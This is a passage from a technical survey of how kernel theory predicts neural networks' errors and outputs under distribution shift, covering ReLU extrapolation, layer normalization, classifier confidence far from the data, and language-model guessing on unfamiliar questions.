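Canatar and colleagues tested the formula on 1,000 images of eights and nines from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, with the labels −1 and 1. They treated these images as the whole input space and drew the training examples uniformly from them. A test distribution is then a list of 1,000 probabilities, and the predicted error changes smoothly with each of them. They used gradient descent on the probabilities to find a "beneficial" test distribution with a low predicted error, and gradient ascent to find a "detrimental" one with a high predicted error. Images with a high probability in one distribution had a low probability in the other.

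They then measured the error at different training set sizes for regression with the NTK of a three-layer ReLU network and for actual networks with 2,000 units per hidden layer. Over 35 random trials, the errors of both closely followed the predicted curves for the uniform, beneficial and detrimental distributions. Because the formula contains no constant fitted to the measured errors, this is strong evidence that it works for wide networks on real images.

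Calculating the predicted curve requires the correct labels of all 1,000 images, because the coefficients aᵢ come from those labels. Someone who knows only the training labels can calculate the network's outputs on new images, but needs further assumptions about the target to predict the error of those outputs. The training and test images also come from the same 1,000, so a network may be tested on some images it trained on.

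Canatar and colleagues also fixed a uniform test distribution and optimized the training distribution for a given number of examples. For 30 examples, the best training distribution favored images near the center of their class and gave a lower error than uniform sampling, so matching the training distribution to the test distribution is not always best when data are scarce. When optimized for P examples, the training distribution generally concentrated on about P images and left out the rest. Such a distribution can do worse than uniform sampling once more examples are available.

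### Why a shift can lower the error

At a single input x, the average prediction misses the target by Σ (1 − sᵢ)aᵢφᵢ(x). At some inputs, the poorly learned patterns are close to zero or their contributions cancel. A test distribution that favors these inputs gives a lower error than the training distribution, even though the model is the same.

Both B and V are linear in the test probabilities, so moving probability from an image with a high expected error to one with a low expected error always lowers the overall error. The best possible test distribution therefore puts all the probability on a single image. When Canatar and colleagues ran gradient descent for longer, the beneficial distribution narrowed toward one image. The error after a shift can therefore be low simply because the test is easy.

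Shifts that alter the images themselves can also help. In *Minimum-Norm Interpolation Under Covariate Shift*, Mallinar, Zane and colleagues (2024) studied linear regression without a ridge, which is kernel regression with a linear kernel. They assumed that training and test inputs vary along the same directions but by different amounts, which makes the overlap matrix diagonal. Each diagonal entry is the ratio of test variance to training variance along one direction. Their bounds show that the error from label noise grows or shrinks with these ratios. On a two-class version of CIFAR-10, blurring the test images reduced the variance and improved accuracy, while adding noise had the opposite effects. The images did not satisfy the assumption about shared directions, so the prediction is fairly robust.

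Mallinar and colleagues found that ReLU networks behaved like the linear model when the inputs had more coordinates than there were training examples, but did best on the unshifted test set when the inputs had fewer. On CIFAR-10, ResNets, a common type of convolutional network, also did best on the original images, and they handled blur better than noise.

### From a physics calculation to proofs

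Canatar and colleagues derived their formula with the *replica method* from statistical physics. They needed the average of a logarithm over all training sets, which is hard to calculate directly. The method instead averages the n-th power of the quantity inside the logarithm, for whole numbers n, then treats n as continuous and lets it go to zero. Nothing guarantees that this last step is valid. The derivation also approximates a sum over many eigenfunctions by a Gaussian variable. The match with experiments suggests that neither step introduced much error here.

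*A non-asymptotic theory of Kernel Ridge Regression* (2024) later proved the error formula for matching training and test distributions and explicitly bounded its inaccuracy for a finite number of examples. In *Optimal Ridge Regularization for Out-of-Distribution Prediction*, Patil, Du and Tibshirani (2024) proved a formula of the same form for shifted test distributions, in the limit where the numbers of examples and features grow in proportion. Their proof requires the features to be linear mixtures of independent variables, with variances that stay away from zero. The eigenfunctions of a typical kernel are all functions of the same input, and their eigenvalues fall toward zero, so the theorem does not cover every case in which people use the formula.

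Patil and colleagues also asked how a shift changes the best ridge. They trained on MNIST to predict a digit's value and removed some digits from the test set. The best ridge was 1.03 with every digit present, 0.48 without fours, 0 without threes and fours, and −0.48 without twos, threes and fours. A negative ridge makes sense in terms of κ, because the unresolved patterns already add some regularization. When this is too much for the new test distribution, a negative ridge removes part of it.

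If the target's coefficients are random and have no preferred direction, the same positive ridge is best for every covariate shift. The target is then a draw from the Gaussian process prior, and the posterior mean is the best prediction at each input separately, so it doesn't matter how often each input occurs. The error can still be large where the training data provide little information about the target, but a change in the test distribution is a reason to change the predictor only if the kernel doesn't match the target.

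More parameters can also reduce the error caused by a shift. *Covariate Shift in High-Dimensional Random Feature Regression* (2021) gives exact formulas, in the high-dimensional limit, for the error of networks that keep their random hidden weights and train only the output layer. In this limit, harder shifts increase the error, and networks with more hidden units than the data require have a lower error and a smaller gap between their errors on the shifted and unshifted test sets.

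Other guarantees hold for general kernels and any target with a small enough kernel norm. *Optimally tackling covariate shift in RKHS-based nonparametric regression* (2022) proves one for cases where the ratio of an input's test probability to its training probability is bounded. The error bound grows with the maximum ratio, but ordinary kernel regression with a suitable ridge comes within logarithmic factors of the best guarantee any method can offer, without reweighting the training examples. In the MNIST experiment the ratio can't exceed 1,000, because each image has a training probability of 1/1,000. If the test distribution includes inputs with zero training density, the ratio is infinite and the theorem gives no useful bound.

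Choosing the ridge is harder without labels from the test distribution. According to the literature review in *Optimal Neural Estimation for High-Dimensional Nonparametric Regression under Multisource Covariate Shift* (2026), Wang (2026) solved this problem for kernel regression by estimating labels for unlabeled test inputs and using them to select the ridge, which gives nearly optimal error rates. *A Minimax Theory of Nonparametric Regression Under Covariate Shift* (2026) gives upper and lower bounds on the error that aren't limited to kernel methods. How fast the error can fall depends on the pair of training and test distributions.

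### Inputs that training never produces

For an input x outside the region that training covers, the value of an eigenfunction comes from its defining equation, rearranged:

φᵢ(x) = (1/ηᵢ) × the average of k(x, x′)φᵢ(x′) over training inputs x′.

The problem comes from dividing by ηᵢ. A pattern can have a small eigenvalue because it barely varies over the training inputs, yet be very large on other inputs.

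For the linear kernel 1 + xx′ and training inputs with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1, the straight-line pattern is φ(x) = 10x, with eigenvalue 0.01. At x = 10 it equals 100, so a test distribution concentrated there has an overlap entry of 10,000. If the target is y = x, with P = 100 and κ = 1 as before, the model learns half of the pattern and its average prediction is x/2. The typical error is 0.05 on the training distribution and 5 at x = 10. With a squared-exponential kernel, which fades with distance, dividing by the eigenvalue can enlarge a pattern only over a limited range.

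Canatar and colleagues observed the effect of small eigenvalues in an experiment with a periodic target and a kernel made of a fixed number of cosine and sine waves. They drew training inputs uniformly from a limited interval. About one example per feature was enough for accurate predictions inside the interval, but accurate predictions outside it required between 100 and 250 examples per feature. Some eigenvalues were almost zero because several of the waves look nearly alike over a short interval.

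They also added noise to digit images, collected the noisy images that the kernel method misclassified, and gave them zero probability in training. Gradient ascent on the test distribution put much more probability on these images than gradient descent did. This agrees with the theory, but it is a weak test because they had selected the images for being misclassified.

The formula assumes that the target continues outside the training region as the same sum of eigenfunctions, which is a more serious difficulty than small eigenvalues. Training data cannot confirm this assumption, because two targets may agree on every input that training can produce and differ everywhere else. The difference adds an error that no amount of training data removes. This problem did not arise for the 1,000 digits because every test image had a positive probability of appearing in training.

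In *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (2026), a digit network's gradient kernel separated the training classes increasingly well during training, but the unseen digits 5 to 9 stayed mixed together. Predictions were poor even for new inputs close to the training distribution and got worse farther away.

Guarantees outside the training region therefore need strong assumptions about the target. *Into the danger zone* (Adcock, Brugiapaglia and Wang, 2026) assumes that the target is holomorphic, meaning that a convergent power series describes it around every point, including points with complex coordinates. The training inputs fill a box, and the test inputs may lie anywhere in a larger box. If the target becomes smooth enough in its later coordinates, the error outside the original box still falls as a power of the number of examples. With only a few coordinates,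 extrapolating at the fast rate possible inside the box makes the result exponentially sensitive to errors in the data. The theorems cover polynomials and specially constructed neural networks, so they show that accurate extrapolation is possible for such targets, but not that an ordinary trained network achieves it.

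## Regression beyond the range of the data: straight lines and plateaus

In this section, "off distribution" means outside the range of the training inputs, such as x = 10 after training at x = 1. The network's output there depends mostly on how the kernel grows as its inputs get larger. For common regression networks, the output either continues in a straight line or levels off.

### Why ReLU networks continue in straight lines

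In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) proved that a two-layer ReLU network trained in the kernel regime becomes linear along every direction from the origin. The slope approaches a limit that depends on the direction and the training data. At distance t from the origin, it differs from that limit by at most a constant times 1/t.

The result follows from the formula for the kernel. Append a 1 to each input to represent the bias, so that x becomes x̂ = (x, 1). Up to a constant factor, the NTK is

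k(x, x′) = |x̂| |x̂′| h(θ), with h(θ) = 2 cos θ (1 − θ/π) + (sin θ)/π,

where θ is the angle between x̂ and x̂′. Now let x move outward along a direction v of length 1, so that x = tv. The length of x̂ is √(t² + 1), which is practically t. Meanwhile x̂ turns toward (v, 0), so its angle with each training input approaches a limit, and the remaining difference is of order 1/t. Each kernel copy k(tv, xᵢ) therefore approaches a straight line in t. The prediction is a weighted sum of these copies, and the weights do not depend on t, so the prediction approaches a straight line too.

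With the single observation y = 2 at x = 1, this kernel predicts 10.03 at x = 10. The slope rises from 0.841 just to the right of the observation to 0.906 at x = 10, and approaches 0.909 as x increases further, so the curve to the right of the observation is nearly straight. To the left, the function approaches a different line with a slope of only 0.09, and the prediction at x = −10 is −0.78.

These figures apply to the part of the output that depends on the labels. The part left over from the random initialization also becomes linear, with a slope that varies between initializations.

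Any finite ReLU network consists of finitely many linear pieces, so it must eventually become linear, but it could still bend many times just outside the data. Xu and colleagues checked how soon real networks straighten out by fitting lines to their predictions outside the training range. R², the share of the variation that a fit explains, was above 0.99 in every case, where 1 is a perfect fit. The networks varied in depth, width, learning rate and batch size, so the prediction holds for more than the two-layer networks covered by the theorem.

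A network that continues in straight lines can match a target only if the target is nearly linear along each direction. In experiments by Xu and colleagues, ReLU networks failed outside the training range on quadratic functions, sums of cosines and sums of square roots. They did well on linear targets under many training settings. With suitable settings, they also learned the sum of the absolute values of the coordinates, which has bends but is linear along every ray from the origin.

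The origin is special because the kernel depends on angles measured from it. *A Special Case of Quadratic Extrapolation Under the Neural Tangent Kernel* (Kim, 2025) studies the reverse case, where all the training inputs lie very far away in one direction and the test input lies near the origin. Kim proves that the network's output near the origin is then exactly quadratic, but reports no experiments.

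A direct calculation supports the quadratic term but not the claim about the other derivatives. With one training input far out on the negative side of the line, the prediction near the origin is proportional to

1/π − x + (2/π) x arctan x.

For small x this is close to the parabola 1/π − x + 2x²/π, though it also has a term in x⁴. Farther from zero, the arctangent levels off and the curve turns into two straight lines. So the quadratic region seems to be the bend between the lines, and it doesn't conflict with the result of Xu and colleagues.

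### When a linear target comes out right

A network needs suitable training data to learn even a linear function. Xu and colleagues proved that a two-layer ReLU network recovers such a function, given enough examples, if the training distribution covers every direction from the origin, as a box around the origin does.

The kernel in their proof has no bias term, so the trained function is exactly proportional to distance from the origin along each ray, and one example determines its values on the whole ray. Suppose the target is y = 2x and the only observation is at x = 1. The kernel then predicts 2x to the right of the origin and 0 to the left. Adding an observation at x = −1 makes the prediction 2x everywhere. In d dimensions, 2d examples are enough to recover a linear target if they lie along d perpendicular directions and the d opposite ones.

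Most networks have biases, and for them covering all directions is not quite enough to recover the correct slope. With the kernel k(x, x′) above, the same two observations give a function whose slope tends to 1.19 instead of 2. Even unlimited observations between −1 and 1 would only raise it to 1.21. Spreading the inputs more widely brings the slope closer to 2, because the appended 1 has less effect. The theorem is therefore best read as describing the limit of widely spread data.

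The experiments confirmed that the directions covered by the training data matter. When Xu and colleagues restricted some coordinates of the training inputs to one sign, or held one coordinate constant, the errors on linear targets became much larger. They connect this to spurious correlations. If camels appear only in deserts in the training photographs, some combinations of features are missing, and the network may extrapolate incorrectly in those directions. The missing blue circle in the earlier example is the same kind of gap.

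The activation function affects which targets a network can extrapolate. Tanh networks extrapolated a tanh target well when the training range was wide enough, but they did not extrapolate other functions well. Two-layer networks with a quadratic activation extrapolated quadratic targets, but four-layer ones did not, because the extra layers produce polynomials of higher degree.

### Building the nonlinear step into the network

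Graph neural networks seem at first to contradict this. They contain ordinary ReLU networks, yet earlier researchers had found that graph neural networks could solve some nonlinear problems on graphs much larger than those in training. A graph neural network stores a list of numbers for each node of a graph and updates the lists in rounds. In each round, a small ReLU network processes every pair of neighboring nodes, and each node then combines the results from its neighbors, usually by adding them.

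Finding shortest paths shows why the choice of combination matters. The classic Bellman-Ford algorithm repeats the update

d(u) ← the minimum over neighbors v of d(v) + w(v, u),

where d(u) is the shortest distance found so far and w(v, u) is the length of the edge. If the graph network takes a minimum over neighbors, its ReLU component only has to learn the sum d(v) + w(v, u), which is linear. If the graph network adds the results instead, the ReLU component must learn a nonlinear function, and it will continue that function in straight lines outside the training range.

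Xu and colleagues compared both designs on graphs with unfamiliar sizes, structures, edge lengths and node features. Taking a minimum gave much lower errors outside the training range, but the designs differed less within it. Taking a maximum also worked much better than taking a sum for finding the largest number of neighbors of any node. For this task, Xu and colleagues also proved that a one-layer network with a maximum learns the exact answer in the kernel regime.

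That proof again requires varied training data. It doesn't apply if, for example, every node in every training graph has the same number of neighbors. Networks trained on such graphs had higher errors. For shortest paths, training on very sparse or very dense graphs worked worse than training on graphs of intermediate density.

The designer can also put the nonlinear step into the inputs. A network trained to predict the motion of bodies under gravity had to learn how the force falls with distance, and it extrapolated poorly to unfamiliar masses and distances. Xu and colleagues then gave it an additional input, the mass of the other body times the displacement divided by the cube of the distance. The network could already calculate this quantity from the positions and masses, but supplying it made the remaining task nearly linear, and extrapolation improved. In each of these cases, someone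 already knew which nonlinear step the problem needed.

### Normalization turns the line into a plateau

*Layer normalization*, a common network component, strongly affects extrapolation. For each input, it takes the values in one layer, subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation. In *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) proved that if an infinitely wide, fully connected network has one such layer anywhere and is trained to convergence on squared error, its expected output over random initializations is bounded over the whole input space.

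They proved that without normalization, some finite training sets lead to outputs that grow without limit. One example is any set where every pair of inputs has a positive inner product and at least one label is nonzero. For ReLU networks of any depth, the kernel grows in proportion to the length of each input, and under these conditions the growing terms can't cancel in every direction.

The simplest case has the normalization directly after the first linear layer. The kernel then depends on the two inputs only through

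S = (x·x′/d + σ²) / √((|x|²/d + σ²)(|x′|²/d + σ²)),

where d is the number of input coordinates and σ² is the variance of the biases. S is the cosine of the angle between the two inputs after appending the bias to each. For one-dimensional inputs and σ = 1, it is exactly cos θ from the ReLU formula. Normalization thus removes the factors |x̂| and |x̂′| from that kernel and leaves h(θ). As x moves outward, the angles approach their limits, and so does the output.

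The table gives the predictions of four kernels after the observation y = 2 at x = 1.

| Kernel | x = −10 | x = 10 | x = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared-exponential, ℓ = 1 | practically 0 | practically 0 | practically 0 |
| 1 + xx′ | −9 | 11 | 101 |
| Two-layer ReLU network | −0.78 | 10.03 | 91.8 |
| The same network with layer normalization | −0.11 | 1.41 | 1.30 |

The normalized network plateaus at about 1.29 on the right and −0.13 on the left. Neither value is the average label, so this behavior differs from the fallback to a constant that often occurs in high-dimensional problems.

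### How large the output can get

The kernel norm gives a bound on the plateau. Let C be the largest value of k(x, x) anywhere, and write ‖f‖ for the kernel norm of f. Every function with a finite norm satisfies

|f(x)| ≤ ‖f‖ √k(x, x) ≤ ‖f‖ √C.

The kernel regression solution has squared norm yᵀK(X,X)⁻¹y. Multiplying by the inverse matrix can increase this by a factor of at most 1/λ_min over the squared length of y, where λ_min is the smallest eigenvalue of K(X,X). If there are n labels and none is larger in size than y_max, the squared length of y is at most n y_max². Therefore

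|f(x)| ≤ √(C n / λ_min) · y_max.

For the ReLU kernel without normalization, √k(x, x) grows like |x|, so the same argument allows linear growth and gives no finite C.

Ziomek and colleagues give the bound as n √(C y_max / λ_min). Their derivation replaces the square of each label with its absolute value, which is valid only when that absolute value is at most 1. The printed bound fails in the one-observation example, where C = λ_min, n = 1 and y_max = 2. It gives 1.41, but the trained network outputs 2 at the observation, which is exactly the bound from the kernel norm. The error does not affect their main conclusion that a finite bound exists.

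Either bound can be far above the actual output. If two training inputs nearly coincide, λ_min is close to zero and the bound is very large. Like the kernel formula, the bound may fail for a network of fixed width when the input is far enough from the training data.

The guarantee also depends on how training sets the weights. Ziomek and colleagues show this by inserting an extra layer with normalization into a network that already fits the data. Two of the layer's units have huge biases of opposite sign, and the others carry the original signal and its negative. The biases dominate the standard deviation, so normalization divides the signal by nearly the same number for all ordinary inputs. The next layer multiplies by that number to recover the original output.

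Any single network built this way still levels off once the signal becomes larger than the biases. But larger biases push that point farther out, so no single bound covers all the weights that minimize the training loss. Knowing that a network contains layer normalization and fits its data would therefore not be enough to bound its predictions. Gradient descent in the kernel regime avoids this problem because it finds a function of small kernel norm.

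### Proteins and faces

The first experiments of Ziomek and colleagues used networks with two hidden layers of 128 units on sine, linear and quadratic targets. Networks without normalization continued the trend at the edge of the data, while those with normalization soon leveled off. Where the normalization was placed made little difference. The theory's qualitative prediction therefore seems to hold even for networks much narrower than it assumes.

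Their next dataset contained 45,730 protein structures, each described by nine physical and chemical features, and the task was to predict a measure of the distances between atoms. They trained on 90% of the proteins with a surface area below 20,000 square angstroms and tested on the other 10% and on all the larger proteins. The table shows the average R² over ten runs. XGBoost is a widely used method that adds up the predictions of many decision trees.

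| Method | R² on small proteins | R² on large proteins |
|---|---|---|
| Network with layer normalization | 0.59–0.60 | 0.50 |
| Network without it | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| XGBoost | 0.61 | 0.27 |

Normalization almost eliminated the extreme predictions that the ordinary network made for some large proteins. Boundedness may not explain the whole improvement, because XGBoost did worst even though decision trees are also bounded, with constant output beyond the last split. The normalized networks evidently leveled off in a way that suited these proteins better, which nobody could have known from the small proteins alone.

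In a second test, Ziomek and colleagues had networks estimate age from photographs of faces, using a data set of over 20,000 images. They trained on the groups labeled White, Black, Asian and Indian, then tested on the fifth group, labeled Others. Every design had two trainable hidden layers on top of a fixed image network. With normalization before the first trainable layer, R² was 0.68 on the four familiar groups and 0.47 on Others. With normalization before both layers, it was 0.66 and 0.42. The network without normalization did about as well on the familiar groups but clearly worse on Others.

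This is weaker evidence for the theory than the protein result. Faces from a new group may still lie within the range of the training features, and a bound that holds arbitrarily far from the data does not imply better accuracy close to it.

### Does extrapolation require the exact law?

*Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) makes the much stronger claim that a model generalizes outside its training distribution only if it computes something with the same structure as the law behind the data. If so, an approximation fitted to examples is reliable only in the region the examples cover, however accurate it is there.

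Part of their evidence comes from networks with 64 hidden units trained on y = x² between −3 and 3. Beyond that range, the ReLU network continued in straight lines. A network of sigmoid units, which level off on both sides, reached plateaus near 20 and 23.

The network with GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that many transformers use, diverged on both sides, with final slopes of −5.93 and 5.50. At x = 200 its output was about 1,100, while the target was 40,000. A single GELU unit grows on one side and goes to zero on the other, but the trained network contained 34 units that grew to the right and 30 that grew to the left. In a further test over several widths, 14 of 15 networks diverged on both sides.

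Kernel theory makes the same prediction. Ziomek and colleagues show that GELU scales like ReLU for large inputs, so its kernel grows in the same way. They also extend their bound to GELU networks with layer normalization. The divergence that Rocha and colleagues measured therefore applies to networks with unbounded outputs and no normalization, as they acknowledge, and not to transformers in general.

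Another experiment used a *radial chirp*, the function sin(x² + y²), which oscillates faster with distance from the origin. The 1,200 training points lay in a quarter ring at distances between 1 and 2.2, and the test points at distances from 2.2 to 4. The average error of an ensemble of six networks was above 4. Always predicting 0 would have given an error of at most 1, because the target stays between -1 and 1.

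A search over formulas recovered the exact function from the same training points. This function repeats whenever x² + y² increases by 2π. For 56.3% of the distant test points, shifting x² + y² by a multiple of 2π gives a value within the training range, so the training data and the period determine the answer. The formula's error on these points was about 10⁻¹⁶. On average, they were farther from the training data than the other test points (1.16 against 0.82), so an alarm based on distance would have flagged the wrong points.

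The experiment shows convincingly that being far from the data is not the same as lacking information. A kernel with the right period would give these points a much lower variance than a squared-exponential kernel would. But the search succeeded because its set of operations included the sine. Without the sine, it returned a wrong formula with a much larger error on the training data. Rocha and colleagues accept that successful extrapolation has usually relied on people supplying the right structure.

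Several results fit their view. ReLU networks extrapolated linear functions, which they can represent exactly, and the graph networks succeeded when their fixed operations matched the algorithm. Rocha and colleagues sensibly add that the training data must also show which function of the right form is correct. A ReLU network can represent a sawtooth with fifty teeth, but it won't learn the other forty-seven from training on three.

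But the word "only" is too strong if generalizing means being usefully accurate. The normalized networks explained half of the variation among the large proteins, and there is no reason to think they had found an exact law of protein structure. Adcock and colleagues' guarantee for very smooth targets doesn't require a model with the exact form either. An inexact model can do well even at unlimited distance. If the target is 2x + sin x, the line 2x is never off by more than 1, although the target grows forever.

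Rocha and colleagues could reply that these models are accurate but not exact, a distinction their paper does draw. The claim is then close to a definition, because a model computes a law exactly only if it computes the same function. A weaker version is more useful. The error can stay small at any distance only if the model and the target grow in the same way, and training data from a limited range cannot establish that they do.

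### Predictable, bounded and correct

An output is *predictable* if someone can calculate it in advance from the architecture and the training data. It is *bounded* if it stays below a fixed limit for every input, and *correct* if it is close to the target. None of these properties guarantees another. A ReLU network trained on x² has a predictable output, but far from the training data that output is neither bounded nor correct. If the network is trained instead on widely spread data from a linear function, its output is predictable and correct but unbounded. Adding layer normalization makes the output bounded, but it is then no longer correct far from the data.

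A network's output far from the training data can be predictable, bounded or correct, and which of these matters depends on the use. Ziomek and colleagues give the example of a system that sets a robot arm's voltages from camera images and receives a brighter image than any in training. A bound on the output could prevent a dangerous voltage, if the bound is below the dangerous level, but the arm may still move to the wrong place. In a classifier, an output that keeps growing along a line usually means growing confidence. Kernel theory can predict the output and sometimes bound it, but whether the output is correct also depends on how the target function continues beyond the data.

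## Classifiers far from their data: high confidence or a default answer

A classifier usually outputs one number for each class, called a *logit*. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total, so the probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. The largest probability is the classifier's *confidence*. Many systems use confidence to decide when to pass a case to a person, which works only if confidence is lower for inputs the classifier tends to get wrong.

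Two results about confidence far from the training data seem to conflict, mostly because they concern different kinds of input. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that a ReLU classifier's confidence approaches 100% as almost any input is scaled up, far beyond the size of any training input. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found that outputs drift toward a cautious default on images and text with unfamiliar content but mostly ordinary size.

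### Scaled-up inputs

Along any ray from the origin, each logit of a ReLU network eventually becomes a linear function of the distance t, because the network has only finitely many linear pieces. The class whose logit has the largest slope wins, and its lead over the others grows in proportion to t. If there are two classes and their slopes differ by 0.5, the lead is about 5 at t = 10, which gives a confidence of 99.3%. At t = 20 the confidence is 99.995%.

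The proof only requires that no two classes have identical slopes in any of these pieces. It assumes nothing about width or training, so the result also holds outside the kernel regime. Temperature scaling, which divides all logits by a constant, is a common remedy for overconfidence, but it only makes the effect appear farther from the data.

Hein and colleagues also proved that if a classifier's logits are weighted sums of squared-exponential kernels, every logit goes to zero far from the data, so all classes get the same probability.

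To test the theorem, Hein and colleagues multiplied random noise images by a growing factor until an ordinary classifier reached 99.9% confidence. The median factor was 1.5 for MNIST, 8.1 for CIFAR-10 and 28.1 for SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. Most of these scaled inputs are not valid images, because pixel brightness has to lie between 0 and 1, and the theorem doesn't cover such a bounded range. But the problem also affects some valid images. When they forced the scaled noise back into that range, at least 98.7% of the results still received more than 95% confidence.

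### Unfamiliar images and text

The default that Kang and colleagues describe is the *optimal constant solution*, the single output that would minimize training loss if the network ignored its input. For cross-entropy, it assigns each class a probability equal to its frequency in the training set. For squared error, it is the average label. They also trained networks to predict a mean and a standard deviation. In that case, the optimal constant solution has a large standard deviation because it must cover all the training labels.

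They trained on eight datasets and tested on related but unfamiliar data.

| Training data | Unfamiliar test data |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | Corrupted versions, for example with added noise |
| ImageNet photographs, 200 classes | Sketches and artistic renditions |
| OfficeHome product pictures | Photographs, clip art and art |
| Living-17 photographs | New subclasses of the same 17 classes |
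| Non-living-26 photographs | New subclasses of the same 26 classes |
| Amazon reviews | Misclassified reviews by other users |
| Skin lesion images | Images of patients from other countries |
| Faces labeled with age | Blurred faces |

Kang and colleagues measured the shift by training a simple classifier to tell training data from test data. Their score is the average probability this classifier gives that a test input comes from the test set. A score of 0.5 means it cannot tell the two sets apart, and 1 means it always can. As the score rose, the networks' outputs generally moved closer to the optimal constant solution, for both convolutional networks and transformers and for all three losses.

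The score measures how recognizable a test set is, which isn't quite the same as how unfamiliar it is. Kang and colleagues point out that a test set containing only one familiar type of training image would also score high. The Amazon result is weaker evidence than the rest because they kept only reviews that the model misclassified, and models tend to be less confident in their wrong predictions anyway.

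A classifier's predictions can also drift towards the default but stay well short of it. In experiments by Hein and colleagues, an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier had an average confidence of 95% on new CIFAR-10 images, 80% on house numbers and 76% on photographs of other objects, whereas the optimal constant solution would have a confidence of 10%.

### What remains when the signal shrinks

Each layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix and adds constants called biases. Kang and colleagues found that the trained matrices respond strongly to only a few directions, with which training inputs align closely and unfamiliar inputs align less. In networks trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the signal from unfamiliar inputs therefore shrank in the later layers, so the output depended mostly on the biases. When the researchers set the signal in one of the last layers to zero, the output was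 close to the optimal constant solution.

The networks that predicted a standard deviation gave larger ones as inputs became less familiar, so smaller outputs alone would not explain all of this.

Kang and colleagues support part of the explanation with a proof. In deep ReLU networks without biases, gradient descent with very small steps favors weight matrices that each respond almost entirely to one direction. If an input's representation at any layer has little component along that layer's direction, the network's output is small. If the last layer has a bias, that bias is proportional to the sum of the labels (+1 or −1) of the training examples closest to the decision boundary. The bias approximates the optimal constant solution only if these examples have the same class balance as the whole training set. The evidence that the biases encode a sensible default is therefore mainly empirical.

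Lanzillotta, Meier and Hofmann (2025), in *Heads Collapse, Features Stay*, found a similar pattern in networks that learn one task after another. Late in training, the differences between the average features of the current classes span a small subspace. The average features of unseen classes were nearly perpendicular to this subspace. Those of earlier classes also became nearly perpendicular to it soon after the network moved on to a new task without reviewing old examples. Their theory predicts that weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at each step, then shrinks both groups' average features toward zero. These results describe averages over a class, so a single unfamiliar image can still produce a strong signal.

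### Length and direction

A small model can show both behaviors. Suppose 60% of the training examples belong to class A, and the network gives A a lead over class B of

4s + 0.405,

where s is the component of the input along the one direction the network has learned. The constant 0.405 is log(0.6/0.4), so an input with s = 0 gets the optimal constant solution.

| Input | s | Probability of class A |
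|---|---|---|
| Typical example of class A | 1 | 98.8% |
| Unfamiliar input of the same length | 0.05 | 65% |
| The same unfamiliar input, 100 times longer | 5 | practically 100% |

How strong a signal a distant input produces depends partly on the number of input coordinates. In a space with d coordinates, a random direction typically has a component of about 1/√d along any fixed direction, which is 0.05 for d = 400. An unfamiliar image can therefore have almost no component along the learned direction. When the input is one-dimensional, every input lies along the learned direction, so a distant input always produces a strong signal.

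The kernel formula gives the same result for wide ReLU networks. Without biases, their NTK is the product of the two input lengths and the earlier function h(θ), which is 2 at 0° and 1/π at 90°. Take n training inputs of equal length, all perpendicular to one another, and a new input of that length perpendicular to them all. The new input is equally similar to every training input, so every label gets the same weight. The part of the prediction that depends on the labels is

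(n/π) / (2 − 1/π + n/π) × the average label.

For n = 1,000, this is 99.5% of the average label, almost exactly the optimal constant solution for squared error. Making the new input 100 times longer multiplies the prediction by 100, but with layer normalization the prediction would stay the same.

Reversion to a default therefore doesn't require feature learning, although the shrinking signals that Kang and colleagues measured probably involve it. The calculation is idealized, since real training inputs resemble one another. If they are more similar to each other than to the new input, the prediction falls short of the average label. With the squared-exponential kernel, the prediction would be zero.

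A classifier's output does not drift toward the default answer when an unfamiliar input produces a strong signal along the learned directions. Kang and colleagues found this for MNIST digits altered slightly to increase the classifier's loss. These digits produced larger signals than ordinary digits in every layer, and their outputs were farther from the optimal constant solution. Hein and colleagues searched near noise images for inputs with high confidence and found them with an average confidence of 100% on all four datasets, so reversion does not protect against someone who chooses the input.

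An exception can also arise by accident. The network that estimated age from faces moved toward the default when Kang and colleagues blurred the images, but away from it when they added impulse noise, which sharply changes scattered pixels. It predicted higher ages as the noise increased, and the researchers suspect it had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. Both changes made the faces less familiar, so a measure of unfamiliarity alone could not have predicted the difference.

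### Choosing the default answer

If a network falls back on a predictable output, its designer can try to make that output a safe one. Kang and colleagues did this for a task in which a system may classify an image or abstain. A correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 4, and abstaining earns 0. They trained networks to predict the reward for each option and then chose the option with the highest prediction. With ten equally common classes, the optimal constant solution predicts

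0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5

for naming any class and 0 for abstaining, so a network that reverts to it will abstain.

On four image datasets, these networks abstained more often as the shift increased, and they received more reward than standard classifiers, which almost never abstained. This comparison favors the method, because a standard classifier could also abstain whenever its confidence is below 80%, the break-even point for these rewards. Kang and colleagues also tested this rule with probabilities calibrated on the shifted test data. It received the most reward, as they intended, but the reward-predicting networks came fairly close without seeing those data.

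Hein and colleagues trained classifiers to default to equal class probabilities on noise images and on the nearby inputs where they found the highest confidence. For the CIFAR-10 classifier, average confidence on house numbers fell from 80% to 26%, with no loss of accuracy on ordinary images. Confidence on photographs of other objects stayed at 76%, so training on noise evidently did little to lower confidence on unfamiliar inputs that look like the training data.

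Language models have a related default. Developers train them on a large body of text (*pretraining*) and then on a smaller set of examples of the desired behavior (*fine-tuning*). In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) studied how fine-tuned models respond to questions that require knowledge they did not acquire in pretraining. These questions came from the same distribution as the fine-tuning examples, so they were unfamiliar only relative to pretraining.

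They hypothesize that a model has difficulty learning the correct answers to unfamiliar examples during fine-tuning, but can still reduce its loss on them by learning one good blind guess for them all. It later gives this guess in response to other unfamiliar questions. The guess is the best constant prediction for the unfamiliar examples alone, which can be very different from the best constant prediction for the whole fine-tuning set.

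Researchers tested this by fine-tuning Llama 2 7B, a model with seven billion parameters, on multiple-choice questions with answers spread evenly over A, B, C and D. On unfamiliar questions, the model's predictions approached 25% for each letter. When the answers to the unfamiliar fine-tuning examples were instead half B and half C, the predictions approached 50% for each of those two.

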